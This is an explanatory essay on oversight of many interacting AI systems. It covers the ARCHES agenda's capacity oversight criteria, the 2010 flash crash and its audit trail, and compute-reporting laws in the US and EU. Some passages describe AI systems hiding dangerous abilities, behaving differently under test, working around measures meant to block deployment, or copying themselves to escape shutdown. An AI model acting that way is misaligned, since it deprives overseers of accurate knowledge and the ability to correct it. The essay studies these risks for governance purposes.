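# Accountability and capability oversight for many interacting AI systems: from the 2020 ARCHES agenda to model registries, compute reporting and agent logs

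## Many owners, many AI systems: what outside oversight has to find out

Outside oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is how people who neither built nor own an AI system learn what it is and what it does, and act on what they learn. Anyone with an interest in the system's behaviour is a stakeholder, including its owner, customers, rival companies, governments and the public. Oversight is already hard when one company runs one system. It is harder when many companies run many systems that affect one another, because each company holds only its own part of the record and an outsider has to put the parts together.

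In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and David Krueger of the Montreal institute MILA treated this as a problem for technical research. They examine twenty-nine research directions for their relevance to existential safety, by which they mean the survival of humanity. They do not try to show that extinction is likely, and they invite readers to apply the ideas to smaller harms, where most of their vocabulary works just as well.

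### Delegation and its four forms

Critch and Krueger describe the relation between people and AI as delegation, in which somebody hands a task to one or more AI systems. Describing it this way keeps responsibility with the humans and doesn't require attributing a point of view to a machine. Delegation takes four forms, each named with the number of humans first.

- **Single/single:** one person, one system. A tenant asks an assistant program to rewrite a letter to the landlord.
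- **Single/multi:** one person, several systems. A café owner has one program drawing up the staff rota, another ordering milk and another taking bookings.
- **Multi/single:** several people, one system. Forty households in a block of flats share the program that runs the heating.
- **Multi/multi:** several people, several systems. Thousands of drivers follow route apps from competing companies, and the apps send them all down the same side street.

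A company or ministry can count as a single human here if it is united enough internally for an AI system to treat it as one person. Critch and Krueger consider the question of when that condition holds to be open for research.

The side street example shows a problem distinctive to the multi/multi case. Each driver got reasonable advice, and each app may have worked as its maker intended. But residents who had delegated nothing had to live with the traffic, and no single app company could tell them what caused it.

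### Why one system does not stay one system

In 2020, Critch and Krueger argued that most technical work on catastrophic risk from AI had concentrated on the single/single case, where the aim is to get one system to do what one person wants. They objected that this case tends not to last once the system is powerful. More stakeholders become involved because outsiders want a share of the control over a system that could affect them. Its creators may also disagree about how to use it, especially if they never expected to succeed and so never settled the matter beforehand. The number of systems tends to grow too, because the creators can make money by selling copies and rival research groups that see what the system can do have a strong incentive to reproduce it.

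The 2020 ARCHES agenda proposes a "multiplicity thesis": soon after somebody learns to delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, there will likely be incentives for more stakeholders to share control of it and for more systems like it to appear. The thesis gives no timetable or measured rate. Secrecy or a legal monopoly could presumably slow this for a while, but both also give outsiders a stronger motive to seek a share of control or build similar systems.

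If the thesis holds, progress on single/single delegation, the easy case, can cause trouble in the hard case of many owners and many systems. For example, a breakthrough could lead several companies to release systems that each serve a different customer, without anyone having designed how those systems interact.

Critch and Krueger set out two views on whether this calls for technical preparation. An optimist expects people to coordinate by ordinary means, as they did with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against ozone-destroying chemicals, which came only fourteen years after scientists discovered the damage. A pessimist points to the First World War, when armies met machine guns and mustard gas with outdated tactics, and to the stock market "flash crash" of 2010. Critch and Krueger decline to predict which view will prove right and argue for preparing anyway. The ozone example also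 seems to support the pessimist, since fourteen years is quick for diplomacy but very slow for software.

### Agents, sub-agents and who sees what

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps and acts through tools or services with little human supervision. An agent asked to arrange a trip might search for flights, check a calendar, pay for a ticket and write to the hotel. It may also start other agents, called sub-agents, give each a piece of the work and collect the results. A sub-agent can run on a different model or on another company's service. The person who asked for the trip may never learn that several systems were involved.

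Even a simple action of this kind involves several parties. The table lists what each can normally see if no law or special contract requires more, though the details vary with settings and terms of service.

| Party | Part it plays | Usually sees | Usually does not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builds the model or agent | Training data, computing power used, test results; also requests and answers, if it runs the model on its own servers | Later use of a model whose files it has released for anyone to run |
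| Deployer | Runs the system and serves it to users | Customer accounts, its own instructions to the agent, the agent's steps on its own service | Details of the training; what happens inside other companies' services |
| User | Sets the task | The request and the result | Many of the steps in between, including sub-agents |
| Tool provider | Runs a service that the agent calls on, such as a search engine or a bank | The requests that reach it, with the account and the time | Whether a person or an agent sent them, for what purpose, and what else the agent did |
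| Compute provider | Rents out the processors | Who pays, for how many machines and for how long | What the machines are computing |

One company may fill several of these roles, as large AI companies often do. When different companies fill them, each has only part of the relevant knowledge. A tool provider, for example, may notice an unusual burst of requests but be unable to trace it beyond an account name. The deployer could trace it, but has no reason to look until somebody complains.

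Sub-agents also make it harder to count systems. Critch and Krueger count units as multiple systems when they are "operationally separated", meaning that information flows freely within each unit but much less freely between units. By that test, a group of sub-agents exchanging short messages is several systems, even if one customer pays for all of them. The count matters when something goes wrong. Critch and Krueger ask what it means to shut a system down if it can first send a copy of its source code to another system. They also leave open whether system A has caused a disaster if A built system B and B did the damage.

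### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The multi/multi problem appeared early in financial markets. By 2010, American shares traded on dozens of venues, where competing firms' programs placed orders at high speed. At 2:32 on the afternoon of 6 May that year, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, according to an excerpt from the regulators' report reprinted in Financial Planning. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* explained that the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very rapidly, were among the first buyers. They built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44.

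When fast traders pass contracts back and forth, volume rises. The selling program's pace is tied to volume, so it sells faster just as real buyers are getting scarce. In this account, that can happen without any program malfunctioning.

In the flash crash of May 2010, broad share indices fell about 5% in five minutes and soon rebounded. More than 300 stocks and funds fell over 60%, and some shares that had been trading at $30 sold for a penny or less, according to *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), a rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The Dow Jones average dropped nearly 1,000 points, which briefly wiped out $1 trillion of market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

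Staff of the SEC and of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, then had to reconstruct the crash. They published preliminary findings on 18 May, twelve days after it, but could not yet identify the causes. By early July the CFTC's staff had a second-by-second analysis of the E-Mini contract, which showed that buyers had been thinning out for most of the day. That contract had a single order book, the list of all standing offers to buy and sell, but the SEC's staff needed the order books of thousands of shares, and no single database held them.

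According to the SEC's account of that work, exchanges and the industry's self-regulatory body each kept their own audit trail in their own format. When the staff joined the trails together, they could not reliably remove duplicate orders or put events from different sources in the right sequence. They instead combined order-book data, more than 5.3 billion records, from the four exchanges able to supply it. The job took nearly five months and captured an estimated 90% of the day's activity. The staff needed this combined data to establish that buyers had withdrawn from the futures market before they withdrew from the stock market. The CFTC and SEC's joint staff report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), is dated 30 September, and the two chairs announced it the next day.

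Most of the trails also identified the broker handling an order but not the customer behind it, and one customer could appear under different names at different brokers. Some firms reported sending orders that the next firm never reported receiving. Neither firm corrected these mismatches, so they stayed in the record permanently.

The SEC had proposed a remedy on 26 May 2010, less than three weeks after the crash, and adopted it on 11 July 2012, effective 1 October. The rule required the exchanges and the self-regulatory body to design a consolidated audit trail that would follow every order in listed shares and share options across all markets, from origin to execution or cancellation, and link it to a customer. The SEC changed the proposal substantially after industry comments. It replaced real-time reporting with reporting by 8 a.m. on the next trading day, and instead of requiring each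 order to carry one identifier throughout, it required the central database to link the events afterwards. The exchanges had 270 days to submit a plan, and most brokers had two years after its approval to begin reporting, which the SEC (2012) extended to three for some small firms. Even if the SEC had approved the plan immediately, most brokers would not have had to report before the spring of 2015, almost five years after the crash.

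The SEC argued that such a trail would have let regulators analyse the crash much faster, but did not claim that it would have prevented the crash. The setting was also favourable, because the firms were licensed, orders were timestamped and regulators were entitled to demand records. An agent that uses a mail service, a code repository and a bank leaves records with organisations that have no common regulator or record format.

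### Exchanging information and commitments

Critch and Krueger define collaboration in oversight as the "exchange of reliable information and commitments between the stakeholders". Sharing records covers the information but not the commitments. The information has to be reliable because a report that nobody can check gives a rival little reason to hold back. Commitments matter because a stakeholder may know everything about a system and still have no promise about what its owner will do next.

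ARCHES builds four objectives on this definition. The most general is to make collaborative governance easier by developing AI technology together with the arrangements for overseeing it. A group of institutions can pool its knowledge, which makes accidents less likely. It also tends to give more weight to goals all its members share, such as survival, than to any one member's private aim.

Another objective is to reduce races between AI developers. If only the builder of a system can steer it, competitors hurry to build first and are tempted to skimp on safety. A system that takes instructions from several parties removes some of that pressure. Critch and Krueger admit that sharing control this way is hard to reconcile with antitrust law when the parties are companies.

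Including groups with different aims in an oversight body could serve the objective of reducing idiosyncratic risk-taking. Suppose one group would gamble with public safety for its political programme, and another for a different aim. Each would suffer from the other's gamble, so each would have reason to object to it. One option is to let every member of an oversight committee order a safe shutdown. However, ARCHES points out elsewhere that whoever captures this power could threaten to switch off something that society depends on.

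Finally, ARCHES proposes existential safety systems, which are organisations of people, automated tools or both that exist mainly to protect the public worldwide. Such a system might watch for dangerous manufacturing capacity, warn of conflicts between states or AI systems, or issue shutdown commands. People would be tempted to misuse it, so many countries would insist on a say in running it, and if they could not agree, nobody would build it.

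Critch and Krueger warn that more collaboration between institutions can also do harm. Institutions that depend on one another become fragile, because one failure can cause others. Their operations can interfere with each other in ways that neither foresaw, and they can collude against competitors or the public. They can also develop groupthink, in which members adjust their beliefs to fit the consensus. Outside contact might correct this within each institution but then recreate it across the whole group. The risk of collusion applies directly to information-sharing, because the detailed exchanges between leading AI companies that help with safety could also help them form a cartel.

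### Five questions for any mechanism of oversight

Critch and Krueger offer no checklist, but their framework and the flash crash together suggest five questions to put to any mechanism of oversight.

1. **Which systems exist?** Copying and imitation multiply systems quickly, and none of the parties in the table above has a list of everybody else's.
2. **What can they do?** Tests of one system at a time can miss the answer. In an example from Critch and Krueger, one group runs a powerful system that lacks a key ability, and another group publishes an algorithm that supplies it. Their capacity oversight criteria, measurable signs that would trigger registration and audit, address this question.
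3. **What have they done, alone and together?** Identifiers and activity logs for agents serve this purpose. The SEC's five months are a fair warning that separate logs, however complete, may not join up.
4. **Who answers for them?** A trail that stops at an account name, or at a sub-agent, has not reached a person or organisation that can put things right.
5. **Which outsiders can learn this, and can they act on it?** An outsider often gets few chances to look at a system, and its owner has a legitimate claim to privacy, so it matters who gets to look and at what. Timing matters as much. In some trading frauds, the SEC noted, the culprits move the money abroad as soon as the trades settle, which then took about three days. A regulator with the data before that can seek to freeze the account.

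## The 2020 proposals: capacity oversight criteria and accountability research

Nobody can inspect every AI project, so outside overseers need a rule for choosing which ones to look at. Capacity oversight criteria, the twenty-sixth research direction that Critch and Krueger examine, are meant to supply that rule. The criteria would describe, in numbers or in words, what a research group needs before it could build a prepotent AI system, which Critch and Krueger define as one that changes the world on a huge scale and that people cannot stop. Registering and auditing the groups that meet the criteria would let outsiders examine systems that companies normally keep private.

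### Where the line would run

Under the full definition, an AI system is prepotent if it meets two conditions. First, deploying it would transform humanity's habitat at least as much as humanity has so far, including through farming and industry. Second, no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if they all suddenly agreed that they should. Redirecting the transformation doesn't count as stopping it.

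Critch and Krueger name three abilities that might make a system prepotent: doing science and engineering better than the world's top experts combined, copying itself and consuming resources too quickly for anyone to intervene, and manipulating whole nations into giving up control of their resources. They compare a system with the second ability to a virus, which can destroy a large organism without being more generally intelligent than it. A system could therefore be prepotent and still be worse than people at many things.

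Critch and Krueger set an extreme threshold because they wanted one that people could agree on. Many people would want outside oversight to begin with much weaker systems, while others worry that oversight stifles invention. Critch and Krueger take no side, but suggest that both camps could accept oversight of any group able to build and deploy a prepotent system. That agreement might lead to worldwide limits on what a group may do unobserved. But with the threshold so high, the criteria, read strictly, exclude everything that has gone wrong so far, including the flash crash of 2010, which fell far below it.

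Critch and Krueger model the trigger for oversight on American farm regulation. Various rules apply to a farm only once its production, land area, service connections or fuel storage exceeds a set level, so that regulators spend effort in proportion to the harm a business could do. For AI, the equivalent triggers would be large amounts of data, communication bandwidth or processing power. Critch and Krueger also cite precedents in biology, including the US National Institutes of Health's guidelines for research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material.

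They want society to end up with agreed lines between four classes of computing activity:

1. activities that are obviously safe;
2. activities that call for precautions by the developers themselves;
3. activities that call for oversight by an outside regulator;
4. activities that nobody may carry out under any conditions, such as building a prepotent system that humanity could not survive.

The direction covers both the capacities that are necessary for building a prepotent system and those that are sufficient. If nobody can build one with less than a certain amount of processing power, a regulator can leave groups with less than that alone. If a certain larger amount is always enough, the regulator has grounds to audit every group that has it. Groups between the two thresholds are harder to judge, and there may be many of them while the science is young.

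### Experiments, and what could go wrong with them

Critch and Krueger suggest starting with games, because testing directly what it takes to build a prepotent system would mean building several of the systems that oversight is meant to prevent. Researchers would measure how much speed, memory and parallel processing a program using a given type of algorithm needs to beat people or other programs. Developers of game-playing AI already take similar measurements.

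Another starting point is the generative adversarial network, a pair of programs that train against each other. One produces fake examples, such as pictures, and the other tries to tell them from real ones. Engineers have to keep either program from pulling ahead too early, which they can do by limiting its computation steps. The more general question is when learning faster gives a lasting advantage. If researchers could answer this, they could run the same test on computer models of human thinking and estimate what resources would let a system learn faster than society can adapt.

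The final step would be a theory that predicts which of two systems will dominate without running them against each other. It might be useful long before anyone could build a prepotent system, because two populations could agree, perhaps by treaty, not to develop technology that would make either "relatively prepotent" over the other. The same mathematics might then help estimate what a non-human system would need to dominate humanity as a whole.

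Each of these steps is a large extrapolation. A game has fixed rules and a score, and a program that wins at one may be useless outside it. The proposal gives no method for turning a margin of victory into a limit on a company's computers. The qualification about the type of algorithm is also important, because a better algorithm gets more out of the same machine. A limit fixed in processing power therefore goes out of date unless somebody keeps revising it.

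Critch and Krueger list three possible side effects of this research. One is that experiments on competitive dominance could favour systems with a general tendency to dominate, which the research is meant to guard against. Another is that publishing what it takes to build a prepotent system could tell malicious people what to acquire, so Critch and Krueger advise some discretion in sharing results. That discretion is hard to reconcile with the purpose of setting limits, because people can only obey a limit they know about. A regulator could perhaps publish the limit and keep the evidence behind it private.

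The remaining side effect is that a published computing limit might encourage groups to acquire just less than the amount that triggers registration, much as drivers tend to travel at or very near the posted speed limit. Critch and Krueger advise setting the criteria in the expectation that many will do this. In practice, the trigger would have to be well below the point of danger, so some harmless groups would have to register.

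All of these criteria concern what a group could build, not how any finished system behaves. Their great advantage is that a regulator can act before a dangerous system exists. But a group's capacity is poor evidence of what its products do once customers have them. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that the scope and severity of an agent's effects may not be apparent during development, partly because users and deployers retrain a model or connect it to new tools. An outsider could use a register of capable groups to decide where to look, but would still need some record of what the systems did.

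### Danger that no single developer sees

Critch and Krueger classify the ways a catastrophe could come about by the developers' role in it. There may have been no single team responsible for the technology. If there was one, it may have failed to recognise that the technology was prepotent, or that humanity could not survive it. Otherwise, the technology may have been deployed without the team's permission, or the team may have deployed it deliberately. The first two possibilities, uncoordinated development and unrecognised prepotence, make the strongest case for tracking systems from outside.

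ARCHES illustrates uncoordinated development with an example of two groups. Group A deploys a powerful system that manages machine-learning development online. The system isn't prepotent because it lacks one key cognitive ability, and a competent audit of Group A would presumably find this. Around the same time, Group B releases an open-source algorithm. An audit of Group B would find clever code but no dangerous system. Group A's system then learns about the algorithm, uses it to acquire the missing ability and becomes prepotent.

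Neither group built the resulting system on its own, so nobody had tried to keep the combination safe. Some members of both groups may have seen the danger and carried on, because each group still gained from its own product. Critch and Krueger compare this to countries that keep emitting carbon for local economic reasons. They warn that if nobody assesses what public algorithms and hardware could do in combination, the world may accumulate "AI pollution" that eventually causes a disaster or amounts to one.

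Capacity criteria could miss this case if a regulator applies them to one group at a time, because both groups could fall below the threshold. To catch it, the regulator would have to count everything freely available as part of every group's capacity. Group B's release would then put Group A over the threshold on the day of publication, even though Group A had done nothing new. The regulator would therefore need to monitor public releases as well as companies, and review its register after each important release.

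A slower version of this scenario does not depend on a missing algorithm. Suppose idealistic founders set up companies that run without people, first in finance or logistics and later in mining and oil drilling. If some combination of these companies could sustain and expand an economy without humans, people would lose their bargaining power over it. Critch and Krueger also count this as uncoordinated development, because the machine economy as a whole could be prepotent even though no single person or institution had deployed it.

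Unrecognised prepotence can happen with a single developer. A system may become prepotent after its release because the developers receive too little information about what it is doing, ignore what they receive, or cannot work out what it implies. The system may also be prepotent before release if the developers don't check for this or reach the wrong answer. In both cases, their safety work is based on a mistaken view of what the system can affect, which makes it more likely that they have also missed a flaw in its goals.

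The system's own behaviour can cause the mistake. A selection process may favour systems that happen to hide abilities people would consider dangerous. A system that can plan and reason about people might also learn to work around the measures meant to block its deployment. Critch and Krueger say that one could call this deception, but that the problem exists whether or not anyone attributes intent to the machine.

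This is a serious difficulty for any scheme that relies on developers' reports. A developer can honestly report that its system is weak and be wrong, and an outside tester can make the same mistake if the system performs differently under test. A trigger based on resources has an advantage because the amount of processing power a group uses doesn't depend on how its system answers questions. Registering a system once, at release, is also not enough. Critch and Krueger treat a system becoming prepotent while in use as equivalent to the deployment of a prepotent system, so a register entry can go out of date without a new release.

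### Watching the hardware

Direction 28 of ARCHES, "reimplementation security", aims to prevent one stakeholder from modifying or rebuilding an AI system in a way that endangers everybody else. Among other measures, Critch and Krueger propose closely monitoring, and in many cases restricting, access to hardware powerful enough to reverse-engineer the software of nearly prepotent systems. They refer the reader back to the capacity criteria here.

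In a few sentences, ARCHES suggests two methods. Compute providers could use machine learning to detect intrusions. For large sets of offline computers, the supply-chain monitoring that businesses use to forecast demand might be adapted to detect large equipment purchases. The stated purpose is to stop people from taking existing systems apart, which is narrower than finding out who is training new ones, although the same purchase records could presumably serve both.

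The rest of Direction 28, by contrast, recommends obfuscating the code of risky systems before sharing them with the public, so that people could use a program without easily understanding its inner workings. This protects against careless copying but also makes the program harder for independent researchers to examine. Critch and Krueger warn that a powerful system using such techniques could prevent anyone from correcting it. An overseer would need access that the public lacks, and someone would have to decide who qualifies.

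### Research as political preparation

Five months after ARCHES, Critch (2020) asked in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* which existing fields of computer science would help most. He published the essay on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, and says he formed its views mostly through writing ARCHES.

Critch's argument is based on "governance demands", social and political pressures for AI technology to produce or avoid certain effects on society. People may demand, for instance, that AI be fair or that it not lead to human extinction. Legislators and professional bodies usually adopt a demand only if it looks technically achievable. If the necessary algorithms are ten years of research away, a company can easily maintain that nobody could comply. That excuse is harder to sustain once researchers have published a method, and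 a company that adopts the method contradicts those still calling compliance impossible. Critch wants computer scientists to anticipate demands ten to thirty years ahead and start on solutions early, but he insists that they not exaggerate how complete the solutions are.

He rated ten fields on several scales, each with a maximum score of ten. Helpfulness measures how much a field helps humanity survive. Neglect measures how far technical progress falls short of what he thinks the world needs, so a field can attract a lot of attention and still score high. The figures for 2030 are forecasts. The table gives six of the fields.

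| Field | What researchers in it work on | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015, 2020 and 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability in machine learning | Making people and institutions answerable for what their systems do | 8 | 8, 7, 5 |
| Interpretability | Understanding how a system reaches its outputs | 8 | 8, 6, 2 |
| Computational social choice | Algorithms for making decisions as a group | 7 | 7, 5, 4 |
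| Fairness | Preventing systems from treating people unjustly | 6 | 7, 3, 2 |
| Preference learning | Getting systems to learn what people want | 1 | 5, 1, 0 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Keeping systems reliable when conditions change | 1 | 5, 3, 1 |

Critch calls the scores "entirely subjective" and says he gave essentially no weight to other researchers' judgement, so the scores are best read as a summary of his argument. The two fields at the bottom score low largely because companies already have commercial reasons to pursue them. Accountability scores high because he hopes that work on opaque programs will make researchers notice how opaque the companies are.

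Critch compares AI development with pharmaceuticals. Most companies are not allowed to knowingly develop synthetic viruses without certification. Certified companies must follow standard safety procedures, and outside auditors check that they do. By his account, technology companies in 2020 faced no comparable rules and could develop almost any algorithm in a private laboratory, including a superhuman system with harmful aims. Some companies employed their own safety researchers, but Critch points out that nobody would let a drug company write its own rules for handling viruses just because it promised that it didn't plan to release them.

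Critch regards the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's law on personal data, as a valuable start because legislators can now amend it instead of arguing over whether to regulate at all. But controls on data would miss some powerful systems. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, reached superhuman skill by using a lot of computation and no human data. Critch therefore argues that society will also need accountability for private uses of computing power, though he declines to say when. This is close to the resource trigger of Direction 26, but it emphasizes a group's accountability more than its capacity.

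He gives accountability only three out of ten for educational value because technical work in the field was so undeveloped. The five works he recommends include a legal paper on the role of explanation, by Finale Doshi-Velez and colleagues, and a paper by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner that tries to define blameworthiness formally, though he says he doesn't accept its definitions. None of the five titles mentions registering or auditing a company. His case for the field thus depends on researchers applying the same attitude to companies as to AI systems, which he hopes they will do.

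### Objections on the Alignment Forum

The strongest objection came from Koen Holtman, who had worked for a maker of medical equipment. Such companies must document every step of development and quality control, including for diagnostic equipment that contains AI. A regulator can audit the records and keep the product off the market if the process looks inadequate. Holtman argued that governments could impose the same duties on developers of other powerful AI without any new technology, so he ranked accountability, interpretability and fairness research lower. Another commenter asked for worked examples of future demands that a lack of research would delay. The thread contains no reply from Critch to either commenter.

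Holtman seems right about paper trails. Much of what Critch wanted from companies, such as certification, standard procedures and audits, already existed in other industries, as his comparison with drug companies shows. But a paper trail records only what a company knew and did. Research still seems necessary to decide how much computing power should trigger an audit, to detect abilities that developers have missed, and to identify which of several companies' systems started a chain of events when the records don't show it.

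Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, used the argument about governance demands to criticise the ranking. He expected most demands to be for some property that people can name in ordinary language but not define exactly, such as fairness. Developers would have to train a system towards the right behaviour and then make sure it kept behaving that way in new situations. That work is very close to preference learning and robustness, the two fields Critch had scored at one out of ten. The thread shows no reply to this either.

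Daniel Filan objected that many demands for accountability are unjust or useless. Established companies can capture their regulator and use it to keep competitors out, and people may regulate activities they neither understand nor want to allow. He also complained that the praise for the European data law conflated the European Union with the people of Europe. Still, he thought giving outsiders a say in what AI companies do would probably help with human survival, because almost everybody wants to survive and outsiders may judge the dangers with less bias.

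Critch replied that he valued the data law because it had led governments to start deciding what companies may design their systems to reason about. He didn't assume every demand was good. He rejected Filan's analysis but accepted the conclusion that researchers should support only legitimate demands. This concession matters for any register or audit, because either can reveal a great deal and still serve the wrong people.

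Alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that the problem called for computer science. He argued that if developers can make a system do what one person wants, firms and governments can use such systems too, and AI systems representing different people can take part in markets and democracies. That would leave the task of improving those institutions, which he didn't think computer scientists were best suited to do. Critch answered that giving everybody more power to pursue their own aims does not make a society healthier and could speed up its destruction. He wanted systems whose structure lets outsiders see that they are beneficial and fair, because otherwise people will fight over what the systems are doing. Christiano and Critch disagreed mainly about how well existing institutions would cope, and neither offered evidence that could settle the question.

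### Influence and resemblance

Critch returned to the subject in 2023 with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Their *TASRA*, a taxonomy of risks from AI to society as a whole, sorts the risks by accountability, meaning whose actions lead to the harm, whether those people are acting together, and whether they mean to cause it. Its first category is diffusion of responsibility, where many people helped create the technology and nobody in particular is answerable for it. Groups A and B would fit in this category.

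ARCHES is linked to later research on tracking AI agents by a shared author and, indirectly, through *TASRA*. Krueger, the other author of ARCHES, is one of twelve people who wrote the 2024 paper on visibility. That paper cites *TASRA* twice, once as one of three taxonomies of AI risk and once in connection with complex interactions between several agents, but it does not cite ARCHES. These links do not show that the measures in the paper came from the 2020 agenda.

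Some similarities between the two are weaker evidence than they seem. Both describe people delegating tasks to AI, but economists had been writing for decades about the difficulty of supervising someone who does a task for you, and Chan and colleagues cite that literature directly. Both also mention the flash crash, which is an obvious example for anyone writing about interacting programs.

The same caution applies to model registers and to rules that make developers report large training runs. They resemble Direction 26 because they attach a duty to something a regulator can count or list. But Critch and Krueger took the resource threshold from ordinary business regulation, and anyone drafting a rule for AI could have done the same. A similar threshold is therefore not evidence of influence, as a citation or a drafter's own account would be.

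## Reporting large training runs

Lawmakers in Washington, Brussels, Sacramento and Albany have all used training compute to decide which AI developers to watch. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler of the Centre for the Governance of AI calculate that one Nvidia A100 AI processor would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, a thousand A100s would take about a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure at which a developer has to notify the European Union.

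### Counting the operations

A language model consists mostly of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training it processes text in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. Predicting the next token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter so that the prediction improves takes about four more. With P parameters and D training tokens, the total compute C is therefore roughly

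C ≈ 6 × P × D

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is more than three times the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but about a third of the 10²⁶ that American lawmakers have used.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer this formula for some "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. Many models use only some of their parameters each time, and for those the full parameter count gives too high a figure. Developers can also work from the hardware:

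C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of processors, L the training time in seconds, H the peak speed of one processor, and U the share of that speed the developer gets. Suppose the developer of the example model used 10,000 Nvidia H100 processors, each with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation. They would perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second and finish training in about 105 days. Having two methods helps an overseer because a developer that understates its training data would also have to explain what its processors were doing.

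Deciding which compute to count is harder than adding it up. As a general rule, the Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributed to a model's abilities, including fine-tuning (further training after the main run) and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. Compute used for tests or for experiments whose results the developer discards does not count.

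The Commission also does not count the compute used to train any larger "parent" model from which the new one learned. Learning from a parent model, called distillation, lets a small model acquire much of a large one's ability, but the small model's report then includes only a fraction of the compute behind it.

An estimate is acceptable if the developer believes it to be accurate within 30%. The example model is over the threshold even at the bottom of that range, about 2.5 × 10²⁵. But a developer could honestly estimate 9 × 10²⁴, be within the margin, and still be over the threshold, because the true total could be as high as 1.17 × 10²⁵. The Commission expects developers below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute during and after training, which should catch some of these cases.

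### Who must report what, and to whom

| Rule | Compute line | What the developer owes | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶; 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Training plans, security measures, holders of the model and test results, to the federal government | Not in force since January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Compute estimate and method, to the European Commission | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
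| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | A public report by the time of release; the largest companies also send risk summaries to the state | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Published safety protocols from the largest companies | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The developer of the example model would have to notify the European Commission, but the model would fall below the general 10²⁶ threshold in all three American texts.

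President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) had the most extensive requirements. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or had shown that they intended to. They had to disclose ongoing and planned training, their protections against sophisticated attackers, and who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters). They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to elicit dangerous behaviour from a model. The compute thresholds were interim, and the secretary could replace them.

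The order also required companies and individuals to report the location and total computing power of any large computing cluster they acquired or possessed, even if it had not yet trained anything. A cluster counted if it was in one data centre, had very fast internal connections and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days. Of the duties discussed here, this comes closest to Critch and Krueger's capacity oversight criteria, because it depended on what a group could train. President Trump rescinded the whole order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

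The EU AI Act sets two compute thresholds. A model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP that can generate language, or turn text into images or video, normally counts as "general-purpose", and its provider (the company that puts it on the market) must provide documentation. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. Companies reserve processors long before a large run begins, so the Commission expects them to estimate the run's compute before it starts. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that open-source models with systemic risk are not exempt.

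The notice can be very short. It should give the compute figure to two significant digits and explain how the provider arrived at it. For the example model, that would be "3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP" and the calculation above. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets.

A provider may argue that its model is an exception, but it has to supply evidence, such as benchmark results or forecasts of them. It can't rely on safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to contain. Filing an objection doesn't suspend the provider's duties. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

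A company that modifies somebody else's model can also become a provider. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the guide is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning would use. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026.

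California, by contrast, uses training compute to determine which developers must publish reports on their models. SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for fine-tuning. The law has applied since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review. By the time a developer releases a frontier model, it must publish a report giving the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use. It doesn't have to tell the state when a training run begins. The report doesn't have to include training compute either, so the public may never see that figure.

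Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their frontier models internally. This is the only routine report under the Californian law that could cover a model before its release, and outsiders cannot obtain it through public-records law.

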